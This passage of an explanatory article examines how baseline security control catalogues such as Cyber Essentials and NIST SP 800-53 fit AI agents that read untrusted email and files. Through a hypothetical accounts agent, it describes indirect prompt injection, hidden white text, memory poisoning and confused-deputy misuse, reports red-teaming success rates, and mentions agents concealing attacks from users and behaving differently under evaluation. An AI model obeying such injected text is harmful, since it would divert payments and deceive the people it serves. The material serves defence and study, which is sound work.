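# Baseline cybersecurity controls and AI agents that act on untrusted input

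## Control catalogues, certification schemes and AI agents

Baseline cybersecurity controls are the safeguards that governments, insurers and large customers expect an ordinary organisation to have, such as a firewall, prompt software updates, a second factor at sign-in, and accounts that give people only the access they need. Several bodies publish lists of these safeguards, and for some lists, outside assessors certify the organisations that meet them. The lists were developed around staff who log in and software that does what a programmer wrote. Organisations now also give accounts to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses what to do next, and many of these agents work on emails, web pages and files written by strangers. How well do the safeguards protect an organisation when an agent holds one of its accounts?

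In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to handle AI security inside their existing cybersecurity frameworks, because an AI system is still software that runs on hardware and connects to a network. They also warn that governance mechanisms designed for human actors do not always carry over to autonomous agents. Both statements can be true, and the only way to find out which controls carry over is to examine each one.

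### Controls, catalogues and baselines

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), defines a security control as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. Confidentiality means roughly that outsiders cannot read the information, integrity that nobody can improperly alter it, and availability that the people who need it can get it. An improperly altered bank account number in a supplier's record is a failure of integrity, even if no outsider sees the record.

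Controls differ in how much they depend on the judgement of whoever applies them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sets the requirements for Cyber Essentials, the British government's certification scheme for basic security. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) requires organisations to install fixes for critical and high-risk vulnerabilities within 14 days of release, which anyone can check by comparing dates. It also requires them to have a process for creating and approving user accounts, but the value of that process depends on who does the approving and how much they know about what they approve.

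A control catalogue is a published list of controls that an organisation either selects from or must meet in full. The largest in common use is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), commonly known as SP 800-53. Its twenty families of controls include access control, staff training, physical protection and supply chain risk, and no organisation would sensibly implement every control.

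A baseline is the minimum set of controls expected of every organisation, or of every system at a given level of risk. NIST publishes three security baselines, for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact, and a privacy baseline that applies at any impact level. An organisation picks the baseline that fits its system, then tailors the controls to its own mission, threats and operating environment. NIST allows this tailoring because no single set of controls addresses every concern in every situation.

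"Baseline" has a stricter meaning in the British scheme. NCSC groups its requirements under five technical controls (firewalls, secure configuration, security update management, user access control and malware protection), and an applicant must meet every requirement that applies to its equipment and services. Applicants do not choose among the controls, so the catalogue and the baseline are the same document. NIST's glossary entry for *control baseline* also includes an engineering usage, in which a baseline is the hardware, software and documentation of a system at a given time. Product manuals that mention a "configuration baseline" usually mean something similar.

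An organisation that works from SP 800-53 and installs an AI agent can choose further controls for it from the catalogue. NIST describes organisations selecting controls for AI systems, modifying them for unusual risks and supplementing them with guidance, using methods similar to those for any other software. By contrast, a fixed list of required controls stays the same until its issuer rewrites it. The NCSC revises Cyber Essentials every year with IASME, the company that runs the scheme. According to IASME's *Important Update* (2026), the review draws on user feedback, breach investigations and IASME's own audits. The 2026 revision added a definition of cloud services, barred applicants from excluding those services from an assessment, and widened the definition of passwordless sign-in. The revised text does not mention AI. A firm may add its own controls for an agent, but it does not need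 them to be certified.

### What a certificate adds

A control catalogue describes what should be in place. In a certification scheme, an outside body confirms that an organisation meets a stated set of requirements, and a certificate records that confirmation. Every certificate has a date and a scope, which is the part of the organisation that the assessor considered. IASME treats a Cyber Essentials certificate as referring to the day it was issued, though a director must also sign a declaration accepting responsibility for keeping the controls in place afterwards. The basic certificate is based on a self-assessment verified by an assessor, and Cyber Essentials Plus adds a technical audit.

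An organisation can have excellent controls without holding a certificate. US federal agencies, for example, must implement a minimum set of controls from SP 800-53, and the process ends when an agency official authorises the system to operate, with no certificate from an outside body. Private companies can choose whether to use the catalogue.

Small firms tend to seek certificates for commercial reasons. ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* (2026) quotes security consultants who say that many larger companies and public bodies now require suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials as a condition of contract, and that certified firms may qualify for free cyber insurance. Even so, only 12% of businesses had heard of the scheme. Customers who require the certificate rely on it instead of inspecting the supplier, so it matters to both whether the required controls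 cover the systems the supplier actually runs.

### The main lists

Six lists account for much of what organisations mean when they describe themselves as "compliant" or "certified" in security.

| List and edition | Issuer | Fixed, or chosen by risk? | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials v3.3 (April 2026) | NCSC, with IASME running the scheme | Fixed: five technical controls, all compulsory | Certificate, at two levels |
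| ISO/IEC 27001:2022, with Annex A | International Organization for Standardization and International Electrotechnical Commission | Chosen by risk; the organisation compares its choice with the 93 controls in Annex A and justifies omissions | Certificate from a certification body |
| SOC 2 (Trust Services Criteria of 2017, with guidance revised in 2022) | American Institute of Certified Public Accountants | Fixed criteria for security, further criteria optional; the organisation designs its own controls to meet them | An accountant's report, which is not strictly a certificate |
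| CIS Controls v8.1 (2024) | Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit | 18 controls, split into 153 safeguards; three cumulative groups according to size and risk | No general certificate |
| Essential Eight (maturity model of November 2023) | Australian Signals Directorate | Fixed: eight strategies; the organisation chooses a target maturity level | No general certificate; assessments are possible |
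| NIST SP 800-53, Release 5.2.0 (August 2025) | NIST | Low, moderate or high baseline, then tailoring | None; an official authorises the system |

Version 3.3 of Cyber Essentials took effect on 27 April 2026, but IASME gave organisations that already had assessment accounts six months to certify against the previous version. Two certificates from the same week of summer 2026 can therefore be based on different versions, and a customer who cares about the difference has to ask. The latest entry on NIST's web page *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016, last updated July 2026) is Release 5.2.0. That release arose from an executive order on cybersecurity and dealt mainly with the safe deployment of patches and updates. It added three controls or enhancements to the catalogue and did not change the baselines. The other four issuers keep their own timetables, so anyone who relies on one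 of their lists should check that the edition in the table is still current.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the one of the six that newcomers most often misread. Its certificate covers a management system, meaning the firm's working procedure for identifying risks, choosing controls and reviewing the choice. Two certified firms may have quite different controls, so a customer who wants to know what a firm has in place must read its Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it chose and explains the ones it left out. In principle this approach suits a new technology well, since a firm with an AI agent ought to notice the new risk and respond to it, but the certificate alone does not show whether a given firm did so. A Cyber Essentials certificate, by contrast, covers specific requirements for passwords, patches and firewalls and reveals very little about how the firm thinks about risk.

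### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, without a person approving each step. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe such systems by their components. How well a control works depends mostly on which component it applies to.

The model at the centre of an agent is a program trained on very large amounts of text that takes text in and produces text out. On its own it cannot open a mailbox or alter a database. The operator gives it text instructions that set out the task and its limits. Tools are functions that connect the model to other systems, for example to send an email, query a database or run code. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the program around the model executes it with whatever credentials the operator has given the agent. The result goes back to the model as more text,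 and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Memory holds notes from earlier work so that the agent can, for example, resume a correspondence. Data sources are the mailboxes, files, databases and web pages from which the program adds material to the model's input.

The agencies also list planning workflows and "triggers", the conditions under which an agent starts work without being asked. Some agents can create sub-agents to handle parts of a job.

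A mail rule that files every message with "invoice" in the subject line has one condition and one action, both fixed in advance by a person. When an agent is told to keep supplier records up to date, the model determines for each message, without a preset table of conditions, whether a record needs changing and to what. ASD's ACSC lists this ability to pursue underspecified objectives among the differences between agents and earlier uses of language models. People buy agents for this ability, but it also means that nobody can list in advance every action a given message will produce.

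*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates access control, which governs the data a program may reach, from action control, which governs, at the moment the program acts, what it may infer and do. It presents these terms as its own working vocabulary, not as an established taxonomy. Employers tend not to separate the two for a human clerk, because an employer who lets someone into the supplier file also relies on that person's judgement about when to edit it. With an agent, the employer has to decide what, if anything, replaces that judgement.

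The definition's approval clause excludes some familiar products, such as an assistant that drafts replies for a clerk to read and send. If a firm lets the same assistant send the replies itself, the assistant becomes an agent, so a firm can acquire an agent by changing a setting, without buying or installing anything.

Much of what an agent reads from its data sources is untrusted input, meaning that someone outside the organisation's control could have written it. Attackers can use it for prompt injection, in which they write text that makes the model follow their instructions instead of the operator's.

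### An example: the accounts mailbox

A hypothetical British firm of 40 people holds a basic Cyber Essentials certificate under version 3.3 that covers its whole IT infrastructure. Its email and accounting package are cloud services. The finance manager has set up an agent, hosted by a software vendor, to handle routine correspondence sent to the firm's accounts address. This arrangement is fairly ordinary, and guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners describes a larger version, in which an agent handles procurement approvals and vendor communications and has access to financial systems, email and contracts.

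Every new message in the mailbox triggers the agent. It has about a page of instructions to answer suppliers' questions, match invoices to supplier records and keep those records up to date. Its memory consists of short notes on past exchanges with each supplier. It has four tools, and it uses stored credentials to sign in to two accounts that the finance manager created for it.

| Tool | Account | What the access allows |
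|---|---|---|
| Read mail | The agent's account in the email service | Every message and attachment in the accounts mailbox |
| Send reply | The same | Sending from the accounts address to any recipient |
| Look up supplier | The agent's account in the accounting package | Reading every supplier record |
| Update supplier | The same | Changing any field in a supplier record, including the bank details |

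The agent cannot make payments. A member of the finance team makes them once a week, and the accounting package takes each supplier's bank details from the supplier's record. Nobody approves the agent's replies or its changes to records before they take effect. The accounts address appears on the firm's website and purchase orders, so anyone can write to it.

All of this falls within the certificate's scope. NCSC includes every cloud service that holds or processes the organisation's data, which covers the email service, the accounting package and the vendor's agent service. It also includes every account the organisation owns, even when a third party uses it. For ready-made online software of this kind, NCSC expects the provider to handle firewalls, updates and malware protection, and the provider and customer to share responsibility for secure configuration. It assigns user access control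 to the customer alone, so the firm has to decide what the agent's two accounts may do.

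## What the catalogues assume about users

The rules that the firm must apply to its agent's two accounts are about people. NCSC wants organisations to make sure that accounts "are assigned to authorised individuals only", each with access to no more than "the user needs to carry out their role". NCSC defines "devices", "servers" and "software" but not "user", so the firm has to work out whether an agent can be an authorised individual from how the rest of the requirements use the word "user".

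### Definitions of "user"

Cyber Essentials comes closest to defining a user in NCSC's table of whose devices an assessment covers. The table lists employees, volunteers, trustees, research assistants, students, outside administrators, contractors and customers, all of them people. The requirements do not mention service accounts, which programs use to sign in to other systems without a person present. The agent's accounts are still in scope, so the sensible reading is that they are user accounts. The firm must then apply to the agent rules about staff changing roles or leaving, though a program does neither in the ordinary sense.

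NIST offers more definitions, and they are inconsistent. In the glossary of SP 800-53, an "organizational user" is an employee or an individual with equivalent status, such as a contractor or a guest researcher. An organisation may consider citizenship when deciding whether to grant that status, which makes little sense for a program. The same glossary defines network access as access by "a user (or a process acting on behalf of a user)", where a process is a running program. SP 800-53 therefore covers programs that act for people, though these entries treat the program as separate from the user.

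Other NIST publications count the program as a user. The *system user* entry in NIST's online glossary includes individuals and processes that act on an individual's behalf. FIPS 200, the federal standard on minimum security requirements, does not require the process to act for somebody, so any process with authorised access is a user. By contrast, NIST's *Information System User* records a definition from guidance on cryptographic keys in which a user is "a human entity".

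The accounts agent easily fits the broadest of these definitions. It is harder to say whether it acts on behalf of an individual. The finance manager set it up, but an incoming email starts each run, and nobody at the firm asks for any particular change to a record. If the agent acts for the finance manager, the manager is accountable for changes that no colleague requested and that a stranger may have suggested by email.

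Wording of this kind can determine whether a control applies. NIST defines a privileged command as, roughly, a "human-initiated" command that administers a system or its security. Under a literal reading, a command that an agent issues by itself is not privileged, however much damage it could do. An optional control in SP 800-53 requires two people to approve privileged commands. NIST lets organisations extend this control to any other actions they choose, but an organisation that applied it only to privileged commands could accidentally exempt those the agent issues by itself.

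### What the rules take for granted

Neither NCSC nor NIST states its assumptions about users outright, so readers have to infer them from clauses written for other purposes. Some of these inferences are stronger than others.

The best-supported assumption is that a user is one identifiable person. NCSC requires organisations to authenticate users with unique credentials and to remove an account when, for example, its user leaves. NIST requires a unique identity for each organisational user and a link between that identity and any process working for the user. It warns that shared accounts carry more risk because they weaken accountability, and it defines non-repudiation as protection against an individual who falsely denies having done something. These measures are meant to let an organisation trace a log entry to somebody who can explain it.

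An agent can have unique credentials too, so an organisation can fully meet these clauses. The log entry then leads to a program whose decision depended on a model, its instructions, notes in its memory and whatever email it had just read. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that an agent may act differently even when the prompts appear identical. An investigator who reruns the agent on the same message may therefore get a different result. A clerk's explanation of a mistake can also be unreliable, but the clerk can at least say whose request they thought they were carrying out.

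The catalogues also tend to treat proof of identity as good evidence of intent. NIST's SP 800-53 glossary describes a privileged user as "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform security functions. An optional control called out-of-band authentication relies on the same assumption. When a user asks a server to do something, the server contacts the user by mobile phone to check that the request came from them. This defends well against an attacker who has got between the user and the server. But if the user is an agent that a hostile email has misled, the request did come from the agent, so it passes the check.

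NIST recognises that authenticated users can cause harm. SP 800-53 has an optional control for disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals, including people who intend harm and people "through whom adversaries will cause harm". The second description fits a manipulated agent fairly well, but the control depends on reliable evidence about the individual. An organisation might gather that evidence over weeks of observing an employee, whereas the accounts agent can read a hostile email and change a supplier's bank details in the same run, which may leave no time to disable its account.

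The catalogues also assume that users can tell the content of a document from an order. No clause states this, because with people it hardly needs stating. A clerk who opens a letter demanding an immediate change of bank details may believe it, and this kind of fraud sometimes succeeds, but the clerk still knows that the letter came from outside and is separate from the employer's instructions.

The assumption is easiest to see in NIST's description of access control, which separates active "subjects" (users and the processes that act for them) from passive "objects" such as files and records. An access policy determines which subjects may use which objects. In this scheme subjects read or change files, and the basic control has no rule about a file whose contents influence the actions of the subject reading it.

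NIST does address the problem for conventional software. In an optional control on injection prevention, it suggests interfaces that keep data separate from code, so that malicious input cannot alter the meaning of a command. Language models have no such separation, according to an NCSC technical director cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. An agent therefore lacks both the clerk's sense of who is giving the orders and the barrier that engineers can build into an ordinary program.

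NCSC knows that people open things they should not. Its requirements describe Jody, who opens a malicious link or attachment while logged in with an administrative account. Ransomware takes over Jody's privileges and encrypts all the data on the network. A separate malicious program does the damage, and NCSC's rules address that program. Organisations must keep administrative accounts away from email and web browsing, and disable any feature that runs files "without user authorisation". An agent in Jody's position could do the damage with its own tools, without any malicious program running. The ban on email and browsing is the more useful of the two rules for agents, because it keeps powerful accounts away from content sent or published by strangers. However, it covers only administrative accounts, and changing a supplier's bank details is ordinary clerical work that doesn't require one.

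Many controls also assume that an organisation can screen, train and discipline its users. NIST defines personnel security as assessing the "conduct, integrity, judgment, loyalty, reliability, and stability of individuals" in positions of trust. SP 800-53 includes awareness training, with optional additions on insider threats and social engineering. The people controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 include background screening, security training and a disciplinary process, and CIS Control 14 calls for a programme of security awareness and skills training. Cyber Essentials has less of this, although NCSC wants organisations to teach people to avoid easily guessed passwords, such as a pet's name.

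Some of these measures have rough equivalents for an agent. A firm can test an agent before giving it an account and rewrite its instructions after a mistake. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may behave differently during evaluation, which is also true of job applicants. Discipline is harder to replace. A clerk who ignores the payment procedure may lose their job, and knowing this makes most clerks more careful. The firm can switch an agent off, but there is no good reason to expect the agent to be more careful because of that.

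The weakest inference is that the catalogues assume users act at human speed. NCSC lists a limit of 10 guesses in five minutes as one way to protect a password, which leaves room for typing mistakes but stops a program from trying thousands of combinations quickly. The limit applies only at sign-in, after which an agent can work as fast as the email service and the accounting package respond.

NIST's inactivity rule relies on users taking "physical action" to log out, and one of its monitoring controls checks for access at times or from places that are unusual for an individual. An agent may work at any hour and from a vendor's data centre. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx told the trade magazine Professional Security that deploying an agent is like taking on a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission. The monitoring control can still be useful, because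 NIST lets each organisation define unusual activity, and a firm could define it separately for its agent. The firm would still need someone to respond in time, and ASD's ACSC cautions that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring.

### Accounts that already belong to software

The catalogues also cover programs and devices. Organisations have given accounts to programs for decades, and NIST includes "system" and "service" among the account types in its main control on account management. Another control requires organisations to identify and authenticate devices before they connect. Optional controls allow an organisation to restrict an account to certain hours, and to create accounts automatically for entities previously unknown to the system. Automatic account creation might suit an agent that creates sub-agents as it works.

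A federal agency could therefore apply SP 800-53 to the accounts agent without inventing a new type of account. It would give the agent a service account, name a person to manage it, specify its privileges, monitor its use and remove the account when it retires the agent. Cyber Essentials covers this in less detail, but NCSC's requirements don't prevent a firm from doing the same.

A typical service account belongs to a program with very little discretion. A nightly backup program, for example, has powerful credentials and copies the files its administrator specified. If the program is genuine and nobody has stolen its credentials, the organisation can predict fairly well what the account will do. The accounts agent has the same kind of credentials, but it also has to judge whether an email justifies accepting a new bank account number. NIST addresses the judgement of people in positions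 of trust through personnel security, which service accounts have never needed.

This evidence supports the moderate warning from ASD's ACSC and its partners in May 2026 that governance designed for humans does not always translate to agents. They mention it alongside immature standards and gaps in security tools, but do not list the mechanisms that fail. Unique credentials translate well, and a disciplinary process hardly translates at all. Whether monitoring for unusual hours translates depends on how the organisation sets it up.

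### A user or untrusted software?

Security specialists disagree about which set of rules should come first. Steve Wilson, chief AI officer at the security vendor Exabeam, argues in Infosecurity Magazine that protecting agents is "far more like defending the humans inside an organization" than like securing traditional software. He considers agents adaptive and prone to manipulation, and therefore more like insider threats than ordinary application components. Parikh makes a similar case in Professional Security, where he paraphrases the NCSC's interim advice as saying that organisations should control and monitor agent activity as they would user activity. Both men work for companies that sell security products, but the analogy still has merit.

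An organisation that classifies an agent as a user will give it its own identity, limit its access, watch what it does and suspend it when something looks wrong. ASD's ACSC adopts part of this approach by advising developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal", an identity with its own cryptographic keys.

The analogy also carries over the human habit of trusting colleagues. In the procurement example from ASD's ACSC, an attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on, then sends carefully worded requests that lead the agent to modify contracts and approve payments. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate privileges for someone who lacks them. Because a trusted identity carried out every action, the logs look normal, which delays detection.

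The opposite view focuses on the program. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), based on IBM researchers' 2025 tests of two proprietary agent products, concludes that organisations must always treat code executed by agents as untrusted. It recommends sandboxing, which confines a program to an environment where it can reach only approved resources, along with strict limits on network connections and checks on the agent's inputs and outputs. The NCSC's interim advice, as Professional Security reports it, also calls for a "robust sandbox" and a way to halt an agent immediately. According to NIST's list, SP 800-53 already has optional controls for running software in confined environments with limited privileges.

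Any workable sandbox must let the accounts agent reach the email service and the accounting package, because the agent needs both to do its job. The sandbox would therefore do little to stop a fraudulent change to a supplier's bank details, which would use an approved tool on an approved system. Malware scanning would not help much either, because NCSC defines malware as software that somebody wrote and distributed to perform malicious actions, and neither the agent nor a plain email fits that definition.

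The table applies controls from both approaches to an email that tries to get the agent to change a supplier's bank details.

| Control | Approach | What it contributes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account with limited access | User | Keeps the agent out of systems it does not need | The agent needs to edit supplier records |
| Monitoring for unusual activity | User | May reveal a burst of changes | One change looks like routine work |
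| Awareness training | User | Helps staff who check the agent's work | The agent does not attend, and rewritten instructions are a partial substitute |
| Sandbox | Untrusted software | Blocks contact with unapproved systems | Both systems involved are approved |
| Malware scanning | Untrusted software | May stop a malicious attachment from running | Plain text contains no program |
| Proof that the agent's code is unmodified | Untrusted software | Reveals tampering with the agent itself | The email leaves the code as it was |

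Eykholt and colleagues use both descriptions. They call agents "controllable insiders" but, in the same discussion, recommend treating agent-executed code as untrusted. Their evidence shows why one label is not enough. The development team behind one of the products had relied on the company's existing monitoring for conventional applications, which did not flag the testers' malicious activity because the actions came from trusted internal services, not outside addresses. The researchers also consider role-based access insufficient, since an agent generates its actions under the influence of untrusted input. They prefer rules based on the user, the sensitivity of the data and the current task. Unlike the accounts agent, both products could execute code. The case for a sandbox is therefore stronger for them, but the point about roles applies equally to the accounts agent.

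The firm could reasonably apply the rules for users when it sets up the agent's accounts and the rules for untrusted software when it decides where the agent runs. It would still have to decide whether an email from a stranger should be able to change the bank details at all, which neither set of rules covers.

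## How text in an input becomes an agent's action

The accounts agent changes a supplier's bank details when the program that runs it sends a command to the accounting package. An email from a stranger can cause this change only if software turns its words into such a command, and the language model makes that possible.

### From the inbox to the supplier record

Suppose a fraudster emails the firm's accounts address, posing as a supplier that the firm pays every month, and asks the firm to send future payments to a new bank account.

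The email triggers the agent, and the program around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. The program adds the finance manager's page of instructions, a description of each tool and the notes on past exchanges with the supplier. It then runs the tool for reading mail and adds the email, including the text of any attachment. Some of that text may be invisible to a person. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, François Deruty of the security company Sekoia compares hidden instructions to the old joke of writing in white on a white background. A model that receives only the characters, without their colour, receives the white text like any other text.

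The program labels each passage to show whether it came from the operator or from a source such as an email, but the labels are part of the same input as the text they describe. Software splits all of it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them to the model as one long sequence. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, traces agent hijacking to this merging of trusted instructions with outside data.

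The model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, given the whole sequence so far. The program selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The resulting text is either ordinary prose or a tool request, which is a short structured text containing the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. For this email, the first request is probably to look up the supplier. The program carries out the request and adds the supplier's record, including the old bank details, to the context.

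The next output could be an email referring the matter to the finance manager, or a request to update the supplier's record with the new account number. Every token in the context can affect which is more likely, including the ones the fraudster wrote.

If the output is a request to update the record, conventional software checks the request's format, signs in to the accounting package with the agent's stored credentials and submits the change. The accounting package confirms that the agent's account may edit supplier records and replaces the old number. It never receives the email, so it cannot distinguish this update from one that followed a genuine change of bank.

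The agent may then thank the sender and save a note that the supplier has changed banks. The next time the supplier writes, that note enters the agent's context and looks like part of the firm's own records. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia warns in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that a false fact planted once can influence an unrelated conversation weeks later. On Friday someone in finance pays the week's invoices, and the supplier's money goes to the fraudster.

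Whether this counts as prompt injection depends on the finance manager's instructions. They tell the agent to keep supplier records up to date, so the email only has to be believable, as it would to fool a clerk. If the manager adds a line forbidding changes to bank details by email, the fraudster needs text that makes the model act against that line, which is indirect prompt injection in the full sense. The line is worth adding because it makes the simple fraud harder, but it cannot guarantee that the agent will comply, because the model processes the line and the email as part of the same sequence of tokens.

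### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection is a similar problem in web development. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program may build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then make the database run it. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a fixed command with an empty slot and separately supplies the visitor's text as the value for that slot. The database never interprets that value as a command.

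*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, warns security professionals not to expect a remedy for language models like the one for SQL injection. David C, the NCSC technical director who wrote it, argues that a database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, or they can mark outside content as data, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

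David C therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of the confusion in a language model. The controls will leave some residual risk, which somebody has to accept. If an organisation cannot tolerate that risk, he thinks a language model may be the wrong tool.

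The older remedy, parameterised queries, helps little in the accounts mailbox example. The accounting package may well use one to store the new account number. The query would protect the database from any SQL in the email, but it would still store the fraudster's number.

Malwarebytes, a security company, dates the first documented SQL injection exploit to 1998 and notes that such attacks still occur, because a remedy works only where developers apply it. David C accepts that websites were compromised for a decade before better defaults spread. Still, a firm can inspect its own code to confirm that every query is parameterised, whereas it has nothing equivalent to inspect in a language model.

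A stronger objection is that next-token prediction does not prove that the risk is impossible to eliminate. Predicting tokens describes how a model computes and leaves open what it has learned to do. Models that predict tokens also write working software, so training could in principle make them ignore instructions in emails almost every time. The argument from token prediction shows that no rule built into the model guarantees this, but it cannot show whether the model will fail once in ten emails or once in ten million. That difference matters a great deal to a firm deciding whether to run an agent.

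David C's wording mostly allows for this. He writes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and he recommends training, marking and design measures that reduce it. He disagrees with more optimistic engineers mainly about how small the remaining risk can get when attackers keep trying, which researchers can measure.

### How often attacks succeed

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the percentage of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. This rate depends heavily on who the attacker was, how much the attacker knew about the target and whether the developers had already seen the attacks.

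CAISI's tests of January 2025 showed that a reassuring result can quickly become out of date. They used AgentDojo, a public test bed where agents use simulated tools for tasks such as office work and banking. The agent ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to attack. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then developed new attacks using a sample of the office tasks and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The attacks also worked in the other simulated environments, so attackers may not need detailed knowledge of a particular firm. The model is now out of date, but the jump from 11% to 81% is a good reason to distrust any test that uses only familiar attacks.

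*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes the same case about published defences, which attackers bypassed once they adapted their methods to them.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect attacks, placed in content from third parties, succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed straight to the agent. The gap was wider for prohibited actions, the category closest to an unauthorised change of bank details, at 36.8% compared with 4.2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6, a more recent model, also succeeded more often through tools and external content than directly through chat.

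*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants had to make the agent perform a harmful action and give the user no sign of the attack in its final answer. In one scenario, text in a marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

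Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that worked through tools, as the accounts agent does, were easier to attack on average than agents that wrote code or operated a screen. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not consistently harder to attack, so a buyer cannot assume that a more capable model is safer.

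These percentages overstate the danger to a typical firm in one respect, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker has to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

In another respect, the percentages understate the risk, because they average over every attempt, including those of people who were still learning. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 44 attacks in their sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models. One template, which presents the task as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios with only small changes. A fraudster who obtains a proven attack therefore has much better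 odds than the average participant had.

Models from mid-2026 resist attacks better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests and risks, describes a test using 1,130 attacks from a newer Gray Swan competition, chosen because they worked on several models. Single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and tested competitors' models through their public services, some of which may include extra safeguards.

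Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers who refine their methods as they go. The safeguards in these tests include probes, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser tests added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool requests. All figures are for the model with extended reasoning on.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
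|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts; 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a screen | 200 | 0.54% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios | No attempts; 0 of 129 scenarios |

Without safeguards, fewer than 1% of attack attempts in the coding scenarios succeeded, but attackers eventually succeeded in about a third of those scenarios. The second figure matters more for a firm that accepts email from anyone, because attackers can keep trying.

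### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances of another, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each malicious email has a *p* = 1% chance of succeeding and an attacker sends *n* = 100 of them, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 therefore has about a 63% chance of letting at least one through.

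The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and published results show how misleading this simplification can be. The table applies the formula to tests that reported both a rate for single attempts and a result for many. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks.

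| Test | Single attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, coding without safeguards | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% of scenarios |

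The formula overestimates the success rate in every row. The most likely reason is that *p* averages scenarios of very different difficulty, while repeated attempts help a great deal only where a weakness exists. If nine of ten scenarios never fail and the tenth fails on 10% of attempts, the average is 1%, and the formula predicts a 63% success rate after 100 attempts. But the attacker would almost certainly break the tenth scenario and never break the others, so the actual success rate would be about 10%.

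Attempts also stop being independent when either side responds to earlier ones. An attacker who learns from failures can raise *p* with each attempt, whereas a defender who notices the attempts can end the series by blocking the sender. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually know less about their target than its testers did, and that repetition increases their risk of detection. Both points protect the accounts agent less, because an attacker can learn from its replies and nobody at the firm routinely reads the correspondence.

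People also sometimes apply the formula to one email sent to many firms, where independence is even less plausible. Firms that rent the same agent from one vendor share a model and probably much of its configuration. An email that fails at one of these firms will therefore probably fail at most of the others, but a successful email may work at many of them.

### What training and safeguards achieve

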